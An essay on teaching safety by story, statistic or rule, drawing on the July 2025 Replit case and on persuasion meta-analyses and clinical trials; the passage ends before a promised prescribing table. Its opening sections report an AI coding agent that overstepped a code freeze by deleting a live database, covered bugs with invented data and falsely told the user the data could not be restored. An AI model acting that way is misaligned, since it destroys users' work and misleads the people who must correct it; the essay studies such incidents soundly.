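# Stories of Failure and Safety Culture in AI Companies

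## What is the difference between teaching safety by story, by figure and by rule?

AI companies, like hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants, depend on their staff to notice risks and act on them. An organisation can teach safety by story, describing a particular failure; by figure, reporting how often failures happen; or by rule, stating what people must and must not do. Most do some of each. Researchers have compared these methods, mostly outside AI, and their work bears on the question of which method changes what practitioners do. Practitioners are the people whose daily work creates or prevents the risk, such as doctors, engineers and AI researchers.

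Narrative evidence is an account of a particular case, with people, events and an outcome, offered as a reason to believe or do something. Statistical evidence consists of counts, rates or averages over many cases, offered for the same purpose. The experiments in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) used an example of each, in which a man asks a work acquaintance whether to open an account at a certain bank. In one version the acquaintance tells him about a friend whose banker found a loan that saved thousands of dollars. In the other the acquaintance mentions that eighty percent of the bank's customers are satisfied. A rule, by contrast, states what to do in given circumstances and need not come with any reason, as when an employer tells staff to use only banks on an approved list.

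In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) count a text as a story only if its events cause one another, happen in order, and happen to or through somebody. The same facts can fail this test when written as bullet points.

### One deleted database, told three ways

Replit's service lets people build software by describing it in plain language, a practice known as vibe coding. An AI agent builds the software by writing code and running commands on its own. In July 2025, the agent deleted a customer's live database. This was an incident, which in safety work means an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit.

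The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On 12 July he was delighted to have built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and did not mind having spent $607.70 on top of a $25 monthly plan. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. Then he found the database gone. According to SaaStr, it had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

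Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The project's instruction file also banned changes without explicit permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" on seeing what looked like an empty database, and that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway on 19 July, and the restoration worked.

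This story has everything Freeman and colleagues ask for, including a character who panics and lies. Some readers objected to the character. In the comments under Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, one asked how an AI can panic, and another answered that a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible excuse from the text it learned from. The objection matters for teaching because a story about a lying agent teaches a different lesson from one about a badly arranged system. The first cause on SaaStr's own list is that a single database served both for trying things out and for live customer data, which the SaaStr team had not known. The Stack, a technology news site, was more sceptical still and pointed out that Replit's beginner documentation already described a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) that covered database changes. These versions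 are all true to the facts but emphasise different ones.

Telling the same event as a figure requires knowing its base rate, which is how often such an event happens among all the occasions on which it could have happened. Suppose one road junction had three crashes last year and another had one. If three million cars crossed the first and fifty thousand crossed the second, the first had more crashes but a car at the second ran twenty times the risk.

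Nobody has a reliable count of how often coding agents delete live data, or of how much the agents are used. The 1,206 executives in the Replit story measure only the size of one loss. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the entry for the Replit case in a public catalogue, rests on five press reports, and its editors point to a similar case that month involving Google's Gemini coding tool. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) covers the loss of a course website's data while its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) covers a rental-software company that suffered a 30-hour outage. These cases came to light because the press picked them up. If a customer quietly restores a backup, the loss doesn't appear in any catalogue. Catalogues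 also usually omit near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a user reads a destructive command on the screen and stops it in time.

Even the known cases are hard to count, because the records conflict about what happened. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose text is AI-generated, lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. Fortune (2026) reported that Grigorev also restored his data, with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. The total therefore depends on whether one counts all deletions or only permanent losses.

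The number of occasions is harder still to find out. Even a full count of Replit's users would not show how often an agent had the power to delete something live. Twenty deletions in a year would be a rate of one in 5,000 if there were 100,000 such occasions, but one in five million if there were 100 million. A manager might ban agents at the first rate and ignore the matter at the second. Replit probably has logs from which its engineers could work out the rate for their own service, but an outsider could not.

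Without a rate, people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. After a burglary on their street, a family may fit an alarm but leave the loose carpet at the top of the stairs, even if a fall is more likely. The shortcut often works because common things are usually easy to remember, but it fails when an example is memorable for some reason other than frequency. Vivid events can mislead practitioners as well as families. Stories can easily trigger the heuristic. Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018), in *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, argue that people store most experience as cases and make sense of new information by fitting it to those cases, which gives a single anecdote great weight.

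Replit quickly responded with new rules. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". In the post, which NDTV reprinted, he announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases (for experiments) from production databases (for live data). He also promised a refund, a mode in which users could plan with the agent without exposing their code, and a postmortem, which is a written account of an incident, its causes, and what will change. Postmortems combine a story with new rules, and software companies have long used them.

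The company's published notes show that it introduced several of these measures. Soon after the incident, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separate databases as in beta testing. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes, includes access to Replit's documentation for the agent, so that it could answer correctly about features such as rollback, and a screen that makes the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) lists the planning mode. In its current documentation, Replit states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it.

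Lemkin's instruction file already forbade unapproved changes, and by SaaStr's account he had repeated the point in eleven warnings in capital letters. A written instruction works only if its recipient follows it every time, whereas Replit's new arrangement removes the access that made the deletion possible. When a user publishes an app, however, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database are also applied to the live one. Replit's software flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who clicks through the warning can still lose a table. SaaStr also doubted that a planning mode would truly enforce a freeze, and Lemkin wrote on 20 July that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds of his complaint.

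### Safety culture and its measurement

Replit could build its rule into software. Much safety work is hard to automate this way, because somebody has to notice a new danger before anybody can write a rule about it. Whether they notice depends on safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that decide how an organisation notices, reports and acts on risk. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* (Ellis, Falkland and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which introduced it after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. *Assessment of the perceived safety culture in the petrochemical industry in Japan* quotes the group's definition, which requires that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". This standard is demanding because it rules out too much attention to a small risk as well as too little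 to a large one. Other writers have proposed more than fifty further definitions. Some of them reserve "safety culture" for lasting habits and values and use "safety climate" for what staff think of their organisation at a given moment.

Staff surveys are the most common measure of safety culture. They ask people how far they agree with statements about their workplace, such as "patient safety is never sacrificed to get more work done", from the hospital survey described in *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*. Analysts then usually report the share of favourable answers. Surveys are cheap, and anonymity helps people be frank. But Ellis and colleagues warn that questionnaires tend to capture surface beliefs and miss underlying assumptions, that the scoring method can change which department looks worst, and that staff who do not reply may differ from those who do.

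A second measure is the reporting rate, the number of incidents and near misses that staff report over a period, ideally adjusted for the amount of work they did. The rate depends on both how often things go wrong and how willing staff are to report them. If a hospital promises not to punish nurses for admitting mistakes, reports may double while care stays the same or improves. A fall in reports can mean that staff are making fewer errors or that they are more afraid to report them.

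Organisations can also look at what people do. An inspector might watch a ward round, or check which of a company's AI agents have passwords that would let them delete live data. This gives the most direct evidence of actual practice, but people behave better when someone is watching, and an inspector sees only a sample.

These measures can give different results even when none is faulty, because one captures what people believe, another what they disclose and another what they do. The SaaStr team would have confidently answered in a survey that their experiments could not touch live data, but a quick check of the system's settings would have shown that both used the same database. *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach* looks for such mismatches by scoring the observable and unobservable parts of safety culture separately and comparing them.

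### The ladder from attention to harm

A safety lesson can succeed in several ways, and researchers have measured all of them. Freeman and colleagues treat engagement, recall and persuasion as separate outcomes, while Dahlstrom and Scheufele distinguish the goals of passing on knowledge, shifting attitudes and changing behaviour. These outcomes can be arranged as a ladder that ends in preventing harm, the purpose of safety work.

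| Rung | What a researcher would check | For an engineer who hears the Replit story |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Did she take the message in? | She reads it to the end |
| Recall | Can she reproduce it later? | A month on, she can explain how the agent reached live data |
| Attitude | Did her opinion change? | She thinks agents should not have that access |
| Intention | Does she plan to act? | She means to remove it from her own project |
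| Behaviour | Did she act? | She removes it |
| Harm | Did less go wrong? | Fewer projects like hers lose live data |

Success on a low rung does not show success on a higher one, because something different can go wrong at each step. The engineer may remember the story but conclude that Lemkin was careless and she is not. Or she may accept its lesson but have a deadline, or lack the authority to change the settings. Lemkin himself wrote "I will never trust Replit again" on 18 July and was using it on 19 July. He later told Fortune (2025) that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data, a remark that belongs on the rung of intention.

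The last step is easy to overlook. People can change their behaviour as they were taught and still suffer the same harm by another route. In Grigorev's case, a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the agent's commands to wipe the site's whole live environment, including its network and services. An engineer who had learned from the Replit incident only to protect the database would have protected only part of what Grigorev lost.

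A safer result also does not always require every step. Replit's separation of databases can protect customers who have never heard of Lemkin. A story might also work indirectly, by influencing the few people who write the rules without changing how anyone else thinks or acts. A researcher who tested only whether ordinary engineers behaved differently after hearing the story would then miss its effect.

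Lemkin's story may have prompted Replit's safeguards, which followed within days. But Lemkin mentioned at the time that Replit was already promising improvements, so some of the safeguards might have come anyway. To find out what effect a lesson has, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it.

A randomised trial assigns people or groups to conditions by chance, so that researchers can credit later differences to the condition. Suppose a library wants to know whether text reminders get readers to return books on time. If it texts only the readers who sign up for reminders, it will mostly reach organised people who return books on time anyway. If a coin toss decides who gets a text, organised and forgetful readers will be split roughly evenly between the two groups, and so will readers who differ in ways the librarian never thought of. A large enough gap in on-time returns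 between the groups is then hard to explain except by the texts.

A randomised trial can show a lesson's effect only on the outcomes it measures, and rare harms are hard to measure. If one engineering team in 200 lost live data each year and a good lesson halved that risk, then in a year-long trial with 100 teams in each group, we would expect an average of 0.5 losses among the untaught teams and 0.25 among the taught ones. The most likely result would be no losses in either group. Trials of safety lessons therefore often measure only behaviour, or something further removed from harm, and other evidence is needed to show whether the lessons reduce harm.

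## Do stories persuade people better than statistics in experiments?

Communication researchers have run dozens of randomised experiments testing whether stories or statistics persuade people more. Most measure attitude or intention, the middle rungs of the ladder, and most do so right after the message. On average, the two are about equally persuasive. But results vary widely, with some experiments favouring stories and others statistics, and the reviews that pool them have reached different conclusions.

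*Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000) describes a fairly typical experiment, in which graduate students wrote 15 messages on topics such as the validity of a college entrance test. Each message had four versions of similar length, with a story, statistics, both, or neither. The paper illustrates a story with Joan, who earned straight A's until she started using crack cocaine and was in jail within a year. It illustrates statistics with a study of 2,000 Californian high school students in which 90% of those using drugs dropped a full grade point.

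In the experiment, 1,270 university students read a message and answered five questions about whether they agreed with its conclusion. The average score was 17.91 with both kinds of evidence, 17.58 with statistics alone, 17.32 with a story alone and 17.22 with neither. Allen and colleagues had predicted this order, and their statistical test supported it. But the gaps were tiny. Individual scores typically lay about five points from the average, and the gap between statistics and a story was 0.26 points, about a twentieth of that distance. A sample of 1,270 students is too small to show that a gap of that size is real.

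### What an effect size means in people

To compare experiments that used different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size. The usual one in this field is r, which ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how strongly the type of message is related to how persuaded people were. An r of 0 means that the type made no difference.

*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) introduced an easy way to picture the size of an effect measured as a correlation, r. Suppose 100 people read a story, another 100 read statistics, and half of all 200 then agree with the message. The number who agree is 50 plus half of r (as a percentage) in the group that read the more persuasive version, and 50 minus that amount in the other group. An r of .10 means 55 people agree in one group and 45 in the other. An r of .016 means roughly 51 and 49.

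This comparison is converted from a correlation, since most experiments score people on a scale of agreement instead of counting how many were persuaded. It also assumes that half of all participants were persuaded. If only 10 in every 100 were, an r of .10 would mean about 13 per 100 in one group against 7 in the other. That is a smaller gap in people, but the higher rate is nearly twice the lower, which could matter to a company with thousands of engineers.

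Some reviews instead report d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of individual scores). For small effects and equal-sized groups, r is about half of d.

### Why the reviews disagree

*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) examines 17 meta-analyses of narrative persuasion published between 1997 and 2023, each of which pools the results of many experiments into one average. The earliest direct comparison, by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss in 1997, found statistics more persuasive than stories. Allen and colleagues later reported the average effect as r = .074, from 16 comparisons with 1,836 people.

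Even that modest lead is uncertain. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, re-analysed the same 16 comparisons and got r = .044. They took the individual results as given, so the difference presumably comes from how each team weighted large and small studies. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true average plausibly lies, ran from -.051 to .139, so the data also fit an average of zero or a slight lead for stories.

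In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention*, Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) analyzed these outcomes separately instead of combining them into a single average. Statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on intentions. They suggest this is because beliefs and attitudes rest mainly on reasoning, as statistics do, whereas intentions depend more on feeling. If they are right, whether a review favors stories or statistics depends partly on which outcomes its experiments measured.

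*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found across 61 papers that stories were more persuasive when the audience was emotionally engaged, because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the reader was personally affected. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was not about health or it affected other people. Booth (2020), in *UTA study*, an announcement from Freling's university, described the finding in terms of people who feel anxious and vulnerable.

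A deleted database is hard to place in this scheme. For an engineer at another company, it is not a health matter and the loss fell on somebody else, so statistics should persuade her better. But if she runs a similar agent on her own customers' data, the threat is severe and personal, and a story might work better.

Xu (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, then pooled 65 comparisons from 50 studies with 13,113 participants, about seven times as many people as in the 1997 data. The average effect was r = .016, with a confidence interval from -.014 to .045, which is indistinguishable from zero. Xu found no overall difference for health topics or for other topics, which is hard to reconcile with Freling and colleagues' results. Among health messages, stories did have an advantage in those urging people to prevent an illness.

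*Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) reports results closer to those of Zebregs and colleagues. In environmental messages, stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while statistics had more effect on attitudes when they described the local situation. Inside a company, a failure rate from the staff's own systems may likewise change attitudes more than an industry average, because it is more local.

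So the evidence for an advantage on intention is a little better than the evidence for an advantage overall. O'Keefe and Hoeken, however, treat attitude, intention and behaviour as interchangeable outcomes, citing earlier work by O'Keefe which found that the three yield equivalent average effects when researchers compare two forms of a message.

They attribute the disagreement to results varying greatly from one experiment to the next. Their prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar experiment would plausibly fall, ran from -.307 to .385 for statistics against stories. In the picture of 100 readers a side, the next experiment could show statistics winning by 69 to 31, or stories winning by 65 to 35. The average can be near zero even when individual experiments have large effects in opposite directions, and a review that includes a slightly different set of experiments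 can reach a different conclusion.

Much of this variation probably comes from the particular messages tested rather than from a general difference between stories and statistics. An experiment usually tests one story against one set of figures, so statistics can come out ahead just because the story is dull. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this design to studying the difference between men and women by measuring one man and one woman.

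Small samples add noise to the results. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed research on 30 choices of message design, such as whether to use humour or frightening content, and the median study had 161 participants. A researcher needs about 780 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = .10. With 161 participants and a true effect of .05 in favour of stories, an experiment could easily produce an estimate anywhere from -.10 to .20.

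O'Keefe and Hoeken also checked whether accounting for conditions, such as the audience or the medium, makes it easier to predict which choice will persuade better. It barely helped, as 97% of the prediction intervals that accounted for one condition still included both positive and negative values. Their only data comparing stories with statistics were the 16 comparisons from 1997, so this result does not refute Freling and colleagues. But it suggests that a rule such as "use stories when the threat is severe" will often fail for a given message even if it holds on average.

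The amount of evidence mattered more than its type. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less (r = .225, equivalent to about 61 in 100 readers persuaded versus 39 in 100). This was one of only two design choices out of 30 whose prediction interval was entirely above zero. Allen and colleagues also got their best result from messages with both a story and statistics. Someone writing up an incident can usually include both.

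### Story against statistics, or story against silence

Many claims about the power of stories come from experiments that did not test statistics. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, reported effects of r = .17 on beliefs, .19 on attitudes, .17 on intentions and .23 on behaviour, all much larger than any effect above. But O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that the control groups in those studies received either no message or an irrelevant one, so the result shows that telling a story persuades people more than saying nothing on the subject.

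The two comparisons are easy to mix up. *Can stories change us?*, an article by the behavioural science consultancy The Decision Lab, calls the controls "non-narrative (control) interventions". A reader could reasonably take that to mean brochures or statistics, and conclude that stories worked better than they did.

The same article describes a trial in Nigeria in which young people who watched MTV Shuga, a television drama with a message about HIV, were twice as likely to get tested eight months later as those who watched a different series. The drama worked, but the trial did not include a group who got the same facts in a lecture, so it doesn't show whether a lecture would have worked as well.

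Some researchers compare a story with a text on the same subject that has no plot, such as a leaflet that gives explanations and reasons, with or without figures. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found that stories were more persuasive across 25 studies (r = .063). The effect was significant for audio and video but not for print, the form most incident reports take. O'Keefe and Hoeken's re-analysis did find a small average advantage for stories in print (r = .055), though again with a prediction interval that reached well below zero.

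*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on film, television and radio. In 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, stories had a persuasive effect of 0.24 standard deviations (an r of about .12) and also changed behaviour. In 14 comparisons with messages that gave the same information without a story, the differences favoured stories but were not statistically significant. For attitudes, the interval ran from -0.54 to 1.43 standard deviations, wide enough to include a sizeable advantage for either format.

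| What the story competed with | Review | Average r | Gap per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Xu | .016 | 2 |
| Statistics (the 1997 data) | O'Keefe and Hoeken | .044, for statistics | 4 |
| A message on the subject without a story | Shen and colleagues | .063, for stories | 6 |
| No message, or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | about .12, for stories | 12 |
| No message, or an unrelated one | Braddock and Dillard | .17 to .23, for stories | 17 to 23 |

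Ma and Nan (2025) reviewed 30 systematic reviews in *The persuasive effects of narratives* and found the same split. The evidence was mixed on whether stories persuade better than statistics, but it favoured stories over anything else they were compared with.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that more people choose to watch or read them. None of these comparisons can measure that advantage, because the researcher chooses what participants see. If 400 engineers open an account of a deleted database and 100 open a table of failure rates, the story could have more effect in total even if it is no more persuasive to each reader. Their review also found smaller average effects in field experiments (0.11 standard deviations) than in laboratories (0.32), and the field average could be zero.

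### How a story might persuade

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for how stories persuade. The best known is transportation, in which readers become so absorbed in a story that they attend more to its events than to their surroundings. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire after the story.

Transportation may work by reducing counter-arguing. People who notice that a message is meant to change their mind tend to think of objections. An engineer who reads that agents must never have access to live data may immediately think of reasons why her project is an exception. If she is absorbed in the account of Lemkin's week, she may not realise that anyone is making a case to her, and so may not think of objections. Some readers still objected, such as those who asked how an AI can panic.

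Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, tested part of this chain by pooling 14 studies that compared a single story with a message without one. Stories were more persuasive by d = .14, or about seven readers in 100. They raised transportation (absorption in the story) by 0.21, and each unit of transportation raised persuasion by 0.05. The product is about 0.01, roughly a fourteenth of the stories' advantage. Only some of the studies measured transportation and statistical power was low, so the true share could be larger, but so far absorption looks like a minor part of the explanation.

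Better memory is another possible explanation for stories' advantage. Events that cause one another may be easier to recall than separate numbers, and Dahlstrom and Scheufele's argument that people store experience as cases also supports this explanation. If it is right, the advantage should grow over time as people forget the figures but remember the plot. The advantage could instead shrink, because readers who are enjoying a story may not think hard about its claims, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner.

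Oschatz and Marker found that the gap in persuasion between the two kinds of message neither clearly grew nor shrank over time. It was d = .14 immediately and .16 at follow-up, a difference that chance could easily explain. The follow-ups took place between one day and six months later, two months on average. Both messages could have faded at the same speed, so the stable gap does not show that the lesson lasted. Rahmani and colleagues report that nearly all studies that measured effects both early and late found them declining.

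The last mechanism concerns how people weigh evidence. *The narrative bias revisited* describes a 1977 study by Borgida and Nisbett, in which a few brief personal accounts influenced students' choice of courses far more than average ratings did. The students gave the small sample too much weight, since an average over a whole class contains much more information than three people's opinions. A reader may likewise neglect a base rate because she is reading about a single case.

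If people make this mistake so readily, we might expect stories to beat statistics more often. One likely reason they don't is that in most experiments, including Allen and colleagues' test, the story and the statistics support the same conclusion, so someone who overrates the story still reaches that conclusion. The error shows when the two conflict, as they do when a memorable failure is also rare. An experiment on persuasion can then count the story as a success even though a safety manager would say it led people to misjudge.

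### What listeners think of the speaker

The choice of evidence also affects how people see the person who offers it. In the five experiments by Clark and colleagues, readers rated people who argued from a story as warmer and people who argued from statistics as more competent. Three experiments used the conversation about the bank, and two used short passages about classroom teaching. Among 235 students who read the bank conversation, the average competence rating was 3.65 out of 5 with statistics and 3.38 with the story, and the average warmth rating was 3.70 with statistics and 3.80 with the story. In another of the bank experiments, telling readers whether the man asking for advice wanted facts or customers' experiences made no difference.

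These impressions influenced whom people chose to work with. In the last experiment, 203 students expected to do a task with a partner and read a passage by each of two candidates. Of those expecting a friendly chat with another pair, 53% picked the partner who had written a story, compared with 35% of those expecting a competition. The partner who used statistics was about equally welcome for both tasks.

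Clark and colleagues did not try to change anyone's opinion, so the experiments do not show that warmth or competence made the advice more convincing. They suggest that a safety team that teaches only through anecdotes might seem friendly but slightly less expert, at least to staff who don't know its members. Staff who have worked with the team for years have better evidence of its competence than one email.

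### Who took part, and what they did afterwards

Few of these experiments measured behaviour. Braddock and Dillard found 40 studies or comparisons that measured attitudes but only five, with 978 people, that measured behaviour. In Oschatz and Marker's review, four of 14 studies, with 932 people, measured behaviour. Stories had the larger effect in those four studies (d = .15), but the lower end of the confidence interval was .013, barely above zero.

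Professionals are even rarer among the participants. Allen and colleagues tested communication students earning extra credit, and Clark and colleagues used students and paid online workers. Half of the studies Oschatz and Marker reviewed recruited at schools or universities. Others addressed members of the public about their own health, for example by encouraging low-income African American women to have mammograms.

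A practitioner who hears about a failure at work is in a different position. She has the training to think of objections and may know some of the base rates. The person at risk is usually somebody else, and Freling and colleagues would expect statistics to do better in that case. She also works under deadlines and rules that a questionnaire does not reproduce. Trials with doctors come closer, because researchers can compare what the doctors do for their patients.

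## Do clinicians act differently after a story than after a guideline?

Nobody has yet shown that clinicians act differently after a story than after a guideline. Four studies gave health professionals either a story or conventional material, and each mainly examined a different outcome. Stories got more doctors to open a guideline and helped them remember what it said. They affected doctors emotionally but did not measurably change their general attitudes to safety. Only one study tracked what doctors prescribed, and its design cannot separate the story's effect from a fall in prescribing that had already begun.

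### Getting a guideline opened

In 2012 the American College of Emergency Physicians published a policy on prescribing opioids. Many doctors never look at such guidelines, and *A Randomized Trial Testing the Effect of Narrative Vignettes Versus Guideline Summaries* (Meisel, Metlay and colleagues, 2016) tested whether stories would get more of them to look. The researchers interviewed 61 emergency doctors and wrote four short vignettes from the interviews. They then randomised 27,592 doctors to one of two versions of the college's daily email newsletter, and 21,226 received it during the nine-week study.

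One vignette opened with a patient saying "It's the same damn pain it always is, just worse." The newsletter excerpt ended with the man lying in the dark, asking for something for his back. The other version, of similar length, introduced the college's policy and began to describe what it covered. Both versions linked to the rest of the text, the policy, and the state's prescription monitoring programme, a database of the controlled drugs that patients have already received.

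Doctors opened the two newsletters equally often, but 4.8% of the story group (509 doctors) visited at least one linked page, against 1.6% of the other group (173 doctors). Across all 21,226 recipients, that gap would mean about 680 more doctors visiting a linked page. Because the doctors were free to ignore the newsletter, as people at work usually are, the trial could detect the advantage Rahmani and colleagues suspected stories have, which is that more people choose to read them.

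However, one of the three linked pages was the rest of the story, and a doctor who clicked to find out what happened to the man in the story counted the same as one who read the policy. Some of the threefold difference may therefore be curiosity about how the story ended. More than 95% of the story group clicked on none of the links. Meisel and colleagues could not tell whether doctors in either group were more likely to change how they practised.

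### Remembering what it said

Some of the same researchers had already tested what clinicians remember. Kilaru and colleagues (2014) gave 82 emergency clinicians in Philadelphia either a summary of the opioid policy or a fictional story that matched the summary in content and length. An hour later, the clinicians wrote down everything they could recall.

Penn Medicine, the university health system where the researchers worked, describes the story in a press release. A friendly middle-aged man named Frank comes to a crowded emergency room with back pain. His doctor can't get into the monitoring database, so she follows the policy and gives him a low dose for a short time. She later learns that he had gotten Percocet, an opioid, from several other emergency rooms in recent months.

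The researchers scored recall of six themes from the policy. Those who read about Frank were significantly more likely to recall three of the six, by between 20 and 51 percentage points. About 54% of responses to the summary contained false or irrelevant material, compared with 21% of responses to the story. Making fewer errors could matter as much as remembering more, because a doctor who misremembers a rule may act on it with confidence.

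*Communicating Guideline Recommendations Using Graphic Narrative Versus Text-Based Broadcast Screensavers* (Sinnenberg, Umscheid and colleagues, 2021) tested memory after a year. Three hospitals had shown two screensaver slides on their ward computers, for 18 seconds at a time. Both slides advised against giving acid-suppressing stomach drugs to patients at low risk of ulcers. One told a story in pictures and the other stated the guideline in words.

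The researchers then sent a survey to 97 residents (doctors in specialist training), and 70 replied. The survey showed both slides with the writing blurred. Of those who replied, 54 recognised the text slide and 43 recognised the picture story. But 30 of those 43 (70%) could recall the story's main message, compared with one of the 54 (2%) for the text slide.

The blurring probably exaggerated the gap, because a drawing with blurred captions still offers many more clues than a blurred page of text. On the text slide, some residents may also have recognised only the logo of Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary treatment. A fairer test might narrow the gap, but would have to narrow it a great deal to close it.

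In both memory studies, the researchers built the story around the guideline, so anyone who remembered the plot also remembered most of the advice. With a real incident, somebody has to decide what the lesson is, and people can disagree, as they did over Replit's deleted database.

### Real patients in the classroom

For *Patients as teachers* (2015), Jha, Buckley and colleagues recruited six patients and five carers who had experienced harm during healthcare, and helped them prepare their accounts. The trial involved 283 doctors in northern England who were in their first year after graduation and had to attend safety training. The researchers randomised 142 to hear the patients and 141 to ordinary teaching.

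Doctors in the story group had two one-hour sessions, each with a 15 to 18 minute account followed by discussion. In one account, a mother described how doctors dismissed her fears about her daughter, L, who had glandular fever. When L began talking nonsense, the mother had to ask three times for the medical team. They took over two hours to come, then decided L was tired. Two hours after her first neurological checks, L had a fit and a cardiac arrest. Intensive care doctors found she had bacterial toxic shock syndrome. The other group watched a slide presentation on the medical regulator's guidance and discussed written scenarios.

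The patients' accounts clearly affected the doctors' emotions. On a scale from 10 to 50, positive emotions such as feeling inspired or determined rose by 3.70 points in the story group and fell by 0.13 in the other group. Negative emotions such as distress and guilt rose by 3.11 points in the story group and 0.21 in the other. Both differences between the groups were almost 0.6 standard deviations, far larger than the effect stories typically have on attitudes.

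Attitudes to safety, however, did not clearly differ between the groups. On the main measure, a 26-item questionnaire scored from 26 to 182, the story group scored only 0.17 points higher after the teaching (confidence interval -3.96 to 4.29). Three to six weeks later, that group's score was about one point lower than the other group's. Both differences were well within what chance could produce.

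The questionnaire may have been too blunt. The researchers' full report to their funder, *Improving patient safety through the involvement of patients* (Wright, Lawton and colleagues, 2016), says that in a pilot it was "not sensitive enough" to pick up differences between the groups. But the journal article says that the pilot gave the team confidence in the questionnaire's sensitivity. The pilot can't show whether the questionnaire was at fault, because the groups would also have scored equally if the story had no effect.

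The objection has some support, since several items on the questionnaire concern working hours or whether errors are inevitable, and a mother's account of doctors who would not listen has little bearing on those. The story group did score higher on the items about patients' role in preventing errors, where one would expect a difference. But with about ten sets of items, there was roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would differ that strongly by luck. The difference had also disappeared by the follow-up, perhaps because the two groups had talked to each other.

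The trial was also small for the size of effect it was likely to find. The team designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, but stories rarely beat other messages by nearly that much. They doubled the sample by running the trial for a second year, but half of the doctors had not fully completed the questionnaire beforehand, which left 122 people in the main analysis. The result is compatible with a benefit of up to 0.37 standard deviations, or with harm of nearly the same size.

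Jha and colleagues were uncertain whether the emotional response would improve behaviour, or whether the stories had negative effects. They didn't specify which effects, but their data suggest one. They asked the doctors to list three lessons they would try to put into practice. Those who had ordinary teaching gave most weight to reporting errors and near misses, keeping accurate notes and following up test results. Those who heard the patients gave most weight to communication, including speaking up and challenging senior colleagues.

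The session leaders had covered the same learning objectives with both groups, so the stories probably drew attention to some lessons at the expense of others. If a hospital replaced its lectures with stories, its junior doctors might be more willing to question a consultant but report fewer near misses. The change could do more harm than good if the hospital depended on those reports to discover new dangers. Jha and colleagues suggested that future courses combine professional teaching with patients' accounts.

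Shame is another possible harm. The scale of negative emotions includes feeling ashamed, and a doctor who feels ashamed of mistakes may be less willing to report them. The concern that the trainees might feel "doctor bashed" had already come up in the pilot.

Stories look better in evaluations without a comparison group. Cooper, Hatfield and Yeomans (2019), in *Animated stories of medical error as a means of teaching undergraduates*, played 200 final-year medical students animated recordings of junior doctors describing their own mistakes and near misses. Of the 104 students who returned a questionnaire, 94% agreed that the session would affect their practice as doctors. The other 96 students may have been less impressed, and a good lecture might have scored just as well. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a course in which patients and relatives taught clinicians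 how to prevent and disclose errors. Most participants reported better communication, but all had volunteered.

In the protocol for the trial of patients' stories, *A randomised controlled trial of patient led training in medical education* (2010), Winterbottom, Jha and colleagues planned to ask the doctors a month later whether they had put their three lessons into practice. The 2015 article reports the lessons but not whether the doctors followed them. The team never intended to count safety incidents, because they thought it unrealistic to detect a change in incident rates or to attribute it to junior doctors who work as part of a larger team.

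### What doctors prescribed

Prescriptions are much easier to trace to a doctor's decision than incidents are. Sinnenberg and colleagues used hospital records to count new prescriptions for acid-suppressing drugs given to low-risk patients at discharge. About a quarter of these patients received one unnecessarily. The table gives the results for the medical wards. An odds ratio below 1 means that patients were less likely to get the drugs than in the three months before the slides appeared.

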